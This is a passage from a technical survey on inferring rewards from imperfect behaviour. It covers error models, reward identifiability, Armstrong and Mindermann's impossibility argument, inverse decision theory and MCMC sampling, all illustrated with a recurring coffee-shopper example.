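An agent may know the present situation but misjudge what its actions will do. Reddy and colleagues model this by applying softmax to soft Q-values calculated with the transition rule the agent believes in, instead of the real one. An action that looks like a mistake may be nearly optimal under the agent's rule.

In the shop that closes tomorrow, a perfect shopper refuses to buy a jar at 8. If she knows tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 2 or 8, then v, the value she puts on a jar, must be below 35. If she is sure the price will be 2, her refusal means only that v is below 62. If she is sure it will be 8, v must be below 8.

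*Human irrationality* (Chan and colleagues, 2021) shows that systematic errors can be informative. In one of its examples, a rational agent moves away from a hole whatever it wants, while an optimistic agent risks falling in to reach the larger reward.

An unrestricted transition rule can explain almost any behaviour. If the observer has seen only one task, for example, a rule under which every action leads straight to the goal fits whatever the agent does. Reddy and colleagues therefore learned the transition rule from several tasks with known rewards before inferring rewards on new tasks. In some experiments, they also used a prior that kept the learned rule close to the real one. In a simulated grid, estimating the rewards and the transition rule together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage method.

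They also tested the approach on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft. The method inferred that the players acted as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Software then used this inferred belief to work out where a player wanted the craft to go next, and chose a control that would take it there. With this help, players landed more often and crashed less. This is indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right, since nobody could observe the beliefs directly. However, the craft also moved 30% more slowly with assistance, which may itself have made the game easier.

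### Limited planning, attention and experience

People can't work out every consequence of a choice. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model an agent that searches for a while, acts on the best partial plan it has found, and searches again when the plan runs out. The procedure has three steps:

1. The agent draws a search budget at random, which limits how many future states it examines. With the settings in most of the experiments, the average is about 38.
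2. It picks states to examine with probability proportional to exp(−f / gamma), where f is the cost of reaching a state plus a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. Here gamma is the randomness of the search, not the discount factor.
3. It carries out the resulting plan faithfully until the plan ends or something unexpected happens.

The planning model attributes mistakes to poor plans rather than to slips in carrying out a plan. In one maze, an agent walks past a key it needs and later returns for it. Softmax over actions treats the return as noise that happens to undo earlier noise, so it still assigns too much probability to the wrong goal. The planning model treats the return as strong evidence of a new plan.

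Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to infer goals along ten such routes. The planning model's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with people's judgements, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. Its advantage in accuracy was less consistent. In the maze domain, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of cases after a quarter of the route, against 44% for a version of Bayesian IRL with access to all the routes in advance. After three quarters of the route, Bayesian IRL was ahead, at 80% to 74%. This test favoured the planning model, which had generated the non-optimal routes. On routes by five people in two domains, the planning model ranked the true goal first 73% and 79% of the time. All the tests used short lists of possible goals, so the rival hypotheses were separate from the start.

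Limited attention leads to a similar model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who first picks which objects to think about, weighing a better plan against the effort of considering more objects, and then plans as if the others didn't exist. A driver who tends to ignore ice may skid into parked cars without wanting to hit them. The likelihood is a sum over the sets of objects the driver may have attended to, so it can have several peaks for the same reason as with lapses. Banerjee and colleagues assumed the reward was known and inferred only the biases of 1,000 simulated drivers. A tendency to ignore traffic cones was easier to identify than a tendency to ignore parked cars, because the danger of hitting a car usually outweighed the bias.

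An agent may also still be learning what it likes. Suppose the shopper had never tried this coffee. If she refused it at 2 and later bought it at 8, she may have discovered that she likes it, which would mean v is high. If she bought it at 8 and later refused it at 2, she may have been disappointed, which would mean v is low. A softmax model with a fixed v gives both orders the same likelihood.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are still learning. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, copying the agent's latest choice is enough to find the best action, but no method can guarantee recovering how much better that action is. If the agent's choices settle into a softmax pattern with a known beta, the observer can recover the rewards, up to an added constant, from how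 often the agent takes each action. This extra information comes from the softmax assumption, so the inferred reward differences may be wrong if that assumption is wrong.

| Error model | A possible explanation of the shopper's two choices | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over actions | Two moderate mistakes, with v near 5 | Mistakes are common when little is at stake and rare when much is |
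| Softmax over paths | The same, since each path here is one action | The data are whole routes, and actions have predictable outcomes |
| Lapses | One random choice, with v low or high | The record is consistent apart from a few gross exceptions |
| False beliefs | She misread a price | The observer can list the facts that the agent may have wrong |
| Hyperbolic discounting | She gave in to temptation at 8, so v is low | The agent abandons plans when a reward comes close |
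| Wrong transition rule | She refused at 2 because she expected a free jar tomorrow | The observer can watch the agent on tasks with known rewards |
| Limited planning | She bought at 8 without thinking of a cheaper shop | Tasks are long, goals are few and agents backtrack or get stuck |

### When the noise level is unknown

So far beta has been 2, but an observer rarely knows how reliable someone is. Suppose the observer considers three kinds of shopper equally probable: one who chooses by softmax with beta at 2, one who does the same but makes a tenth of her choices at random, and one who always chooses at random. To compare them, the observer averages the likelihood of the two choices under each error model over all values of v between 0 and 10. This average measures how well the model predicts the choices when v is unknown.

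| Error model | Average likelihood of the two choices | Probability after the two choices | Probability after ten more, consistent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, beta = 2 | 0.000004 | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |
| Softmax with lapses | 0.021 | 8% | 98% |
| Purely random | 0.25 | 92% | 2% |

The two choices alone favour the random shopper, whose behaviour gives no information about v, so the posterior for v is nearly flat, with the ends only about 1.2 times as probable as the middle. Treating beta as a continuous unknown, without lapses, causes the same problem. The average likelihood is 0.25 when beta is 0, 0.025 when it is 0.5 and 0.0014 when it is 1, so the posterior for beta concentrates near zero.

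The observer can rule out randomness by watching the shopper make other choices. Suppose she chooses ten times between two identical jars whose prices differ by 2, and always takes the cheaper one. The observer learns nothing about v from these choices, because both jars are worth the same to her, but does learn that she is reliable. The probability of taking the cheaper jar all ten times is about 0.001 for a random shopper and 0.50 for one who sometimes lapses. The posterior then has two peaks again, with the ends about 15 times as probable as the middle. After only four such choices, lapses and pure randomness would have been about equally probable.

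A negative beta would fit even better at first. A shopper with a beta of −2 reliably prefers the worse option, so she will probably buy at 8 and refuse at 2 if v is between those prices and not close to either. The average likelihood is 0.60, higher than for any of the other three. The ten cheap jars would also rule this out, but an observer without them would need a prior that favours sensible choices to do so.

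A single beta may also be too crude. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers beta in contexts where cognitive biases are likely to distort judgement. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives each feature of a task its own beta. After a robot asks a person to pay attention to certain features, it treats the next demonstration as reliable evidence about those features and weak evidence about the rest.

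### Learning the errors from data

An observer might try to learn how people err instead of choosing an error model by hand. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They used a neural network to try to learn an agent's planner, the procedure that turns its reward function into behaviour.

Behaviour alone can't identify both the planner and the reward, because a planner that ignores its reward and always produces the observed behaviour fits every reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still isn't enough, since an agent that maximises a reward acts exactly like one that minimises its negative. They needed one more assumption, and tried two:

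- **Known rewards on some tasks.** They trained the network on 7,000 tasks where it had both the reward and the behaviour, then used it to infer rewards on 1,000 others.
- **Near-optimal behaviour.** They first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted planner and rewards together to fit 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

Each task was a 14-by-14 grid with seven squares that gave a positive or negative reward. The simulated agents were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, and each type also had a noisy version that chose actions by softmax. Shah and colleagues planned optimally with each inferred reward and measured what percentage of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

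| Method | Noise-free agents | Noisy agents | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal agents only | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network trained on softmax agents only | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Planner learned by assuming near-optimality | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact calculation with a fixed rational planner | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. The method without known rewards had to begin with optimal agents, and earned only 3% when it didn't. But the network planned imperfectly. With an optimal agent, exact calculation earned 98%, while the planner learned from known rewards earned 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning biases.

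However, when the results are broken down by noise, exact calculation did best on noise-free agents, even though five of the six types were biased, and failed badly on several of the noisy ones. In these grids, a wrong assumption about noise did more damage than a wrong assumption about bias. One reason is that, as Shah and colleagues point out, an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and going there is enough to score well. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the inferred reward function is right.

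Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the imperfect planner and train a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to map behaviour directly to rewards. On the same grids, the network matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards for every type of agent. It also worked when a simulated robot arm only gestured towards a goal instead of picking up an object and placing it there. A policy trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

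The method still needs known rewards for training, and new behaviour must come from the same distribution as the training examples. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and under suitable conditions, the method's answer approaches the mean of the posterior. For the shopper whose v is probably low or high, that mean is 5, so a perfectly trained network would output 5 and reveal neither the low nor the high hypothesis.

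### Inferring rewards and errors together

Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between fixed assumptions and fully flexible learning. Several recent projects follow this approach by specifying a few possible kinds of error and estimating their strength together with the reward.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* infers both the preferences and the decision-making limits of AI models playing three games about shared resources. The unknown preferences are the weights a player puts on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Since a player may look only one step ahead, a selfish-looking move can come from selfish preferences or from a failure to consider later rounds.

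The researchers told the models to adopt 24 sets of priorities and compared the inferred preferences with these instructions. The two broadly matched, with differences between models and games. Estimating errors and preferences together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did, and a fit to one game was somewhat predictive in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict behaviour in the games. Good prediction supports estimating errors and preferences together, but two different combinations of them can predict the same choices.

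Changing the circumstances can help to separate them. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider agents that care about each other. With two agents, each one's reward is its own benefit plus lambda times the other's, where lambda measures altruism and can be negative. A shopper who values a jar of coffee at 5 herself might pay 8 if her flatmate values it at 6 and her lambda is 0.5. The purchase is not a mistake, but an observer who ignored the flatmate would overestimate how much she values the coffee herself.

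Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching agents in different groups can separate altruism from personal benefit if the groups behave differently enough. They also compare two ways of handling suboptimality. The first assumes softmax choice with a prior over beta. The second assumes only a prior on how close to optimal the agents' policies are, and infers a distribution over those policies and then over the agents' rewards. In their experiments, the second method performed significantly better than methods that made specific assumptions about behaviour.

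## Which differences between rewards behaviour can reveal

An observer can't distinguish between all reward functions, even with the right error model and an endless record of behaviour. *Equivalent rewards* are reward functions that predict the same behaviour under a given error model. Any record is equally probable under each of them, so their relative probabilities are the same in the posterior as in the prior. An observer who doesn't know which rewards are equivalent may mistake an assumption in the prior for something learned from the data.

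Suppose first that the observer knows the error model, including beta. The ambiguity is much worse when the observer doesn't know how the agent turns its reward into behaviour.

### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Adding the same number to every reward leaves behaviour unchanged if the agent can't end the task. In the grid with an exit, subtracting 1 from the reward of every step makes the exit more attractive, because leaving avoids further deductions.

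Doubling a softmax agent's rewards changes its behaviour in the same way as doubling beta. An observer who knows beta can therefore learn the scale of the rewards, but one who doesn't can learn only the product of beta and that scale.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. The observer picks any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state (0 for states where the task has ended) and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

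R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + gamma × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent now receives gamma × Φ(s′) for reaching s′, which is worth the same as receiving Φ(s′) one step later. At that next step it loses Φ(s′), so the two cancel. Only the first term, −Φ(s), remains, and it is the same whatever the agent does. Every Q-value in state s therefore falls by Φ(s), and the differences between the actions' Q-values don't change.

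Suppose the shopper can store one jar, a jar costs 7.1, drinking the coffee is worth 10 to her and gamma is 0.9. She can buy a jar or wait when she has none, and drink the coffee or keep it when she has one. We then assign a potential of 0 to having no jar and 10 to having one.

| State and action | Original reward | Original Q-value | Shaped reward | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No jar: buy | −7.1 | 10 | 1.9 | 10 |
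| No jar: wait | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Jar: drink | 10 | 19 | 0 | 9 |
| Jar: keep | 0 | 17.1 | −1 | 7.1 |

Under both rewards, buying beats waiting by 1 and drinking beats keeping by 1.9. With beta at 2, she buys with probability 0.88 and drinks with probability 0.98 under either reward, so no amount of observing her in this shop can show which one she has. The original reward describes someone who dislikes paying and likes coffee, while the shaped reward describes someone who enjoys shopping, doesn't care about coffee and slightly dislikes having a jar in the cupboard.

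Adding a constant c to every reward is the special case where every state has the same potential, −c / (1 − gamma).

### What a complete record can settle

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out all the rewards that fit a known policy. Their agent receives a bonus for varying its choices, which makes it apply softmax to "soft" Q-values. For such an agent, the observer can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward will then fit:

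R(s, a) = (1 / beta) × log P(a | s) + v(s) − gamma × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. Counting parameters gives the same result. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers free, one for each state. In the two-state shop, the reward has four numbers, and the observer learns only two, the gap between the actions in each state.

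Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) extended this to rewards that also depend on the next state in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They proved that a softmax policy with a known beta determines the reward up to two kinds of change, whether the softmax uses ordinary or soft Q-values. One is potential shaping. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if half of all jars arrive broken, a reward of 10 for an intact jar and 0 for a broken one produces the same behaviour as a reward of 5 for each.

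A perfect agent reveals less, because its policy shows which actions are best but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues proved that its policy is consistent with every reward that has the same optimal actions in each state. If the observer sees only the paths a perfect agent takes, the rewards in states the agent never visits are almost unconstrained.

Asking someone to compare path fragments can reveal more about their reward than watching them act. Suppose a person compares every possible pair of fragments, including single steps and empty paths, and errs according to softmax with a known beta. Skalse and colleagues proved that the probabilities of the answers then determine the reward of every possible step, leaving no constant or potential undetermined. If the same person never erred, the answers would reveal only how they rank the fragments. Both results assume unlimited data and a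 correct error model.

### What a second environment adds

The two descriptions of the shopper, as a coffee drinker and as someone who enjoys shopping, predict different behaviour once her circumstances change. If gamma falls to 0.5, a coffee drinker stops buying, because paying 7.1 now for a reward of 10 at the next step is worth −7.1 + 0.5 × 10 = −2.1. Someone who enjoys shopping, and gets 1.9 from each purchase, keeps buying. Their behaviour would also differ if the shop took the money and never handed over a jar.

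Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that watching two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition rules is often enough to determine the reward up to an added constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) interprets their condition for this as requiring that no non-constant potential in one environment changes the rewards in exactly the same way as a non-constant potential in the other. In the two-state shop, any change in gamma meets the condition. But if the agent's actions never affect the next state in either environment, each state can have its own hidden constant and the second environment doesn't help.

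The two environments should also differ a lot, because the observer solves linear equations to find the reward. If gamma changes only from 0.9 to 0.89, small errors in the estimated choice probabilities can become large errors in the reward.

A deadline can help distinguish between rewards, as a second environment can. On the last day, someone who buys coffee to drink won't buy another jar, because there will be no chance to drink it, but someone who enjoys shopping will. In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) studied maximum-entropy agents with a fixed deadline and deterministic transitions, in environments where the agent can get from any state and action to any other. They proved that, if the deadline is far enough away, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of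 every loop the agent can make.

Kim and colleagues use the example of a neuroscientist who studies what a mouse wants by watching it in a maze. If the mouse has to switch between two rooms at every step, the number of visits to each room is the same on every path from the same start. Adding a bonus to one room then adds the same total to every path, so the mouse's choices can't reveal the bonus. If the mouse can stay where it is, paths differ in how long they spend in each room, and its choices reveal what each room is worth. A maze with one place where the mouse can stay still therefore meets the condition.

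The result can fail when transitions are random. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, a large reward in one state has no effect on its choices, because it can't make that state more likely. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch extended the result to random transitions, provided that the agent's actions have different enough effects on how much time it can expect to spend in each state.

These differences matter most when someone uses the inferred reward in new circumstances. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars and has rarely changed them much. Economists estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and used them to predict the effects of a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax. A model that only described past behaviour could not have predicted these effects. But more than one reward fits the old behaviour, and the prediction depends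 on which one the economists' assumptions picked out.

Skalse and colleagues proved that when rewards may depend on the next state, a reward learned in one environment and transferred to another can imply any average reward for an action whose outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment. In the broken-jar example, both rewards give an average of 5. If all jars start to arrive intact, one gives 10 and the other still gives 5. However, an observer who only wants the best policy in the original environment can use any reward altered by shaping or redistribution.

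### Priors and normal forms

An observer who ignores equivalence between rewards may count one hypothesis many times. Suppose the observer lists ten candidate rewards. In one, the shopper values coffee at 1, and the other nine are shaped versions of a single reward in which she values it at 9. A uniform prior over the list gives the higher value a probability of 0.9 before the observer has seen her do anything.

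Continuous parameters cause the same problem. In the shop that sells coffee only with a mug, her choices depend only on the total value of the pair. If the observer gives the coffee and the mug separate uniform priors from 0 to 10, a total of 10 is ten times as probable as a total of 1, because many more splits add up to 10. To treat all totals alike, the observer would have to put the uniform prior on the total.

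One remedy is a *normal form*, a rule that picks one member of each set of equivalent rewards. In the two-state shop, the observer could set the rewards for waiting and for keeping a jar to 0. Only one shaped version of any reward meets both conditions, which leaves what a purchase costs her and what drinking the coffee is worth. The observer can then put the prior on those two numbers. If beta is also unknown, the observer should fix the unit of reward, for example by counting each unit of money as 1, and put a separate prior on beta.

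A prior on the raw rewards would still favour some equivalent rewards over others, often without the observer noticing. Suppose each of the four rewards in the two-state shop has a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 3. Because this prior favours small rewards, the shaped version (1.9 for buying and −1 for keeping) is about 3,300 times as probable as the original (−7.1 for buying and 10 for drinking). No amount of data from the shop would change this ratio, but a standard deviation of 10 would reduce it to about 2.

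A normal form is harmless as a way of counting hypotheses, but it becomes an assumption about what the agent wants when the reward is used in a changed environment. Another normal form subtracts the value of each state, so that every reward is the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. The four rewards become 0 for buying, −1 for waiting, 0 for drinking and −1.9 for keeping. The observer's predictions for the original shop would be the same, but on the last day the observer would now predict another purchase. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* points out that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly make a similar assumption, treating the agent as if it never looked ahead.

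### When the planner is unknown

So far, the observer has known how the agent goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a planner p, which contains all of the person's biases, and a reward function R. To rule out limited data as a problem, they assume that the observer already knows the complete policy and so can predict every action perfectly. The remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward.

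Any reward can be part of such a split, since the planner may ignore it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three splits that fit any policy. Applied to the shopper's two choices, they are:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces "buy at 8, refuse at 2" whatever the reward.
- She gets a reward of 1 for buying at 8 and for refusing at 2 and 0 for doing otherwise, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
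- She gets a reward of −1 for buying at 8 and for refusing at 2 and 0 for doing otherwise, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

For every correct split of a policy into a planner and a reward, there is another that is wrong. If a planner p and a reward R produce the policy, so do the opposite reward, −R, and an anti-rational planner that responds to any reward as p would respond to its opposite, because the two reversals cancel. For example, a person who pursues what she wants fairly well behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and fails just as consistently.

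An anti-rational shopper can even look like the best explanation. Suppose v is 5 and beta is −2. Buying at 8 or refusing at 2 leaves her 3 worse off than the alternative, yet she makes each choice with probability 0.9975. The probability of the record is then 0.995, compared with 0.25 under purely random choice and at most 0.047 under the model with lapses.

This explanation failed when the observer then saw her take the cheaper of two identical jars ten times, but only because the observer had assumed that paying more is bad for her. If her reward for buying were instead the price minus v, she would like spending money and dislike coffee. With beta at −2, she would then take the cheaper jar as reliably as a sensible shopper who likes coffee and dislikes paying. Reversing the signs of both beta and the gap in Q-values leaves the probability of every possible record unchanged.

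Observing behaviour in a second environment can separate equivalent rewards when the planner is known, but no number of environments can distinguish a planner and reward from the pair with both reversed, because the two pairs produce the same behaviour in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this limit to Hume's argument that facts about what is never imply what ought to be without a further assumption.

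### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of both. Their argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has the planner and the reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the policy.
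2. Anyone who has the policy can build the three wrong splits listed above with a few extra lines of code. They are therefore only slightly more complex than the policy, and close to the simplest pairs that fit.
3. Reversing the signs of a planner and its reward also takes only a few lines. The anti-rational split is therefore about as complex as the right one.
4. The right split is probably more complex than the simplest ones, because it also has to specify which actions are biased and by how much.

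The last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples such as an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The policy contains the amounts people would pay, but a reasonable split also has to contain how much of each amount is bias, and the bias was stronger for chocolate than for wine. They add that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating what people want from their mistakes.

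These examples show that the right split is complex, but they don't show that something simpler produces the same policy. If people's actions come from something like a planner and a set of desires, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain both. The three wrong splits would then be more complex than the right one, though perhaps only slightly, and the anti-rational split would remain.

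How much "slightly" matters depends on the prior. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit of program, so 20 extra bits reduce it by a factor of about a million. Armstrong and Mindermann leave the acceptable number of extra bits to judgement. In the conference reviews (NIPS, 2018), one reviewer of the draft asked for an upper bound on a similar constant. The reviewer at first doubted the assumption that biases are complex even given the policy, but found the reply convincing and called the simplicity argument the paper's main contribution.

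The two sides of the anti-rational comparison are especially hard to rank by length. An engineer can write the same routine to maximise a reward or to minimise a cost, and neither version is clearly simpler. The code alone isn't enough to tell whether the person wants the quantity in it or wants to avoid it.

Acting on the wrong reward could be costly. The *regret* of a policy is how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents whose reward signal is corrupted. If every reward function remains possible, then for any policy π that an assistant follows, there is a reward function R for which

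regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × (the largest regret of any policy under any reward function)

Suppose an assistant must choose coffee or tea for someone, and each could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always picks coffee, it risks the worst possible regret, 2, which occurs when coffee is worth −1 and tea is worth 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other policy has a lower maximum. This is a worst-case bound, so it doesn't imply that an assistant with reasonable beliefs about drinks would do this badly.

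### Assumptions that can break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* that behaviour alone can't supply. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People often agree when they judge each other's desires and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. For the shopper, assuming that she would rather keep her money is enough to rule out the reversed reward. But an observer can't rely on asking people which of their choices were mistakes, because their answers can depend on things as trivial as the order of the questions.

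Near-optimality is one such assumption, and Shah and colleagues used it to learn planners from behaviour. It rules out anti-rational planners, but not every wrong split. A shopper who gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does is perfectly rational and has a regret of 0. To exclude this explanation, the observer must also restrict the reward, for example to a function of the price and the coffee that doesn't depend directly on her choices.

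Evidence about how the agent makes decisions may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls his bet. She may want to win his money and think she will because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think she will because of his confidence. These rewards are opposites, but an observer who could read her decision procedure could tell them apart. If she wanted to win, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, whereas if she wanted to lose, she would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below one half.

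The observer would still have to know that the part of the procedure labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, which is much harder to establish in a brain than in a labelled program. Statements about what someone wants raise a similar problem because they are also behaviour. To use them as evidence, an observer has to assume something about the speaker's honesty and self-knowledge.

### Decisions under uncertainty

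A few assumptions can be enough to recover preferences exactly, even from people who make systematic mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies *inverse decision theory*, in which an observer watches someone make a series of yes-or-no decisions while unsure which answer is right. Its main example is an emergency room doctor deciding whether to treat patients for a heart attack.

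Four costs describe the doctor's preferences, one for each combination of decision and truth. Suppose that leaving a healthy patient alone costs 0, treating a healthy patient costs 3, treating a heart attack costs 2 and missing one costs 14. Laidlaw and Russell proved that any such set of costs has a normal form with a single number c, as long as right decisions cost less than wrong ones:

c = (3 − 0) / (3 + 14 − 0 − 2) = 0.2

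In this form, right decisions have a loss of 0, an unnecessary treatment has a loss of c and a missed heart attack has a loss of 1 − c. An optimal doctor treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c. If the observer sees her treat patients at 25% and send them home at 15%, c lies between 0.15 and 0.25. Missing a heart attack is then three to almost six times as bad for her as treating someone needlessly.

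The observer needs to see borderline cases. If every patient clearly does or doesn't have a heart attack, a good doctor makes the same decisions whatever c is, and no number of decisions reveals it. Laidlaw and Russell proved that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ log(2 / δ) / (p × ε)

decisions, where p is roughly how densely the patients' probabilities lie around c. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

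They model a suboptimal doctor as one who makes the best decisions she can with a limited set of rules, such as rules that use only some of the data. Suppose a doctor looks at blood pressure but not heart traces. She treats a patient with low blood pressure and a clean trace, whose real risk is 5%, and sends home one with normal blood pressure and a bad trace, whose real risk is 60%. If we assume she used all the data, c must be both at most 0.05 and above 0.6, a contradiction like that of the shopper who buys at 8 and refuses at 2. But if the average risk is 30% with low blood pressure and 10% with normal blood pressure, an observer who knows what she looks at can conclude that c is between 0.1 and 0.3.

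If the observer knows the set of rules, the required number of decisions follows the same formula as for an optimal doctor, with p measured on the probabilities that the doctor's rules imply. This result requires that raising c never makes the best rule in the set treat anyone it didn't treat before. If the observer knows only a family of possible sets, exact recovery is still possible under a further smoothness condition, but the required number of decisions grows with 1 / ε² instead of 1 / ε.

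Laidlaw and Russell assume part of what behaviour can't show, so their result doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's. They assume that right decisions are better than wrong ones, which excludes a doctor who wants patients to die and chooses badly. The observer also has to know how likely each patient is to have a heart attack, and the doctor must minimise her expected cost within her set of rules. Knowing how her decisions fall short of optimal helps to identify c, whereas merely assuming that they are close to optimal would not be enough, even with unlimited data.

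### Which ambiguities are ridges and which are separate modes

Most changes that leave behaviour the same are continuous, so they produce ridges in the posterior. Raising the potential from 0 to 10 gradually turns the coffee drinker's reward into that of the person who enjoys shopping, and every reward on the way fits the behaviour equally well. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward produces a separate mode instead.

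To see why, let the shopper's reward for buying be m × (v − price), where m is how much she cares about money and may be negative. Her choices depend on m only through beta × m. If this product is 2, beta = 2 with m = 1 fits as well as beta = 1 with m = 2, and all the pairs that fit equally well form a curved ridge. Beta = −2 with m = −1 also fits equally well, but it lies on a second ridge, where both numbers are negative. Any path between the two ridges must pass through a point where beta or m is 0, and there she chooses at random. Suppose she has taken the cheaper of two identical jars ten times, with prices that differ by 2. Those choices are about 850 times less probable if she chooses at random than they are on either ridge.

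| Ambiguity | Shape in the posterior | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Added constant | Straight ridge | A normal form, or a task the agent can end |
| Potential shaping | Flat region with one dimension for each state | A normal form, a sufficiently different environment or a deadline |
| Scale of the reward, with beta unknown | Curved ridge | A fixed unit, such as money |
| Reversed planner and reward | Two mirror-image ridges | An assumption about what the agent wants or how rational it is |
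| Planner that ignores the reward | No effect on the prior for the reward | An assumption about the planner |
| Lapse at 8 or lapse at 2 | Two separate modes | More choices, especially at prices near 5 |

The prior can change these shapes. A bell-shaped prior turns a ridge into a hump, while a prior that is high at both ends of the reward scale can split a ridge into separate modes that cannot be distinguished using any data from the same environment. An observer who finds two modes should therefore check whether they predict different behaviour anywhere. The shopper's two modes do, because at a price of 5 she will usually buy if v is near 9 and refuse if it is near 1.

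## Drawing samples from a posterior with several modes

An observer can calculate the posterior for the shopper by trying a hundred values of v, but this doesn't work when the reward has many parameters. In a 3-by-3 grid with a separate reward for each square, ten possible values per square give a billion reward functions, and the observer has to plan with each one to find its Q-values. The usual alternative is to draw a sample in which each reward function appears in proportion to its posterior probability. If the posterior has separate modes, the sample should include reward functions from all of them in the right proportions, but many standard methods can't ensure this.

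### Markov chain Monte Carlo

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) builds the sample by moving from one reward function to another. At each step, the algorithm proposes a reward near the current one and compares their posterior probabilities. It moves to the proposed reward if that reward is more probable. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the proposed reward's posterior probability divided by the current one's, and if it doesn't move, it records the current reward again.

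For the shopper who bought at 8 and refused at 2, under softmax choice with no lapses, the likelihood of her choices is 5.4 in a million if v is 3 and 3.1 in a million if v is 2. The chain therefore accepts a move from 3 to 2 with probability 3.1 / 5.4 = 0.57, and always accepts a move from 2 to 3. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends 1.7 times as long at 3 as at 2, which is also the ratio of their posterior probabilities. The same holds for every pair of neighbours, so in the long run the share of time the chain spends at each reward matches that reward's posterior probability. The algorithm uses only ratios, so the observer does not have to calculate P(D), the denominator in Bayes' rule.

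How long this takes depends on the proposals. Bajgar and colleagues explain that the chain rejects most large random jumps, while small jumps produce samples that closely resemble each other.

### PolicyWalk, line by line

Ramachandran and Amir designed an MCMC algorithm for rewards, called PolicyWalk. It works on a grid of reward functions with a fixed spacing:

1. Pick a random reward function R on the grid.
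2. Find the optimal policy for R by policy iteration, which evaluates a policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats.
3. Pick one of R's neighbours on the grid at random and call it R′.
4. Calculate the Q-value of every action under R′, assuming that the agent follows the old policy afterwards.
5. If any action now beats the one that the old policy picks, run policy iteration again, starting from the old policy.
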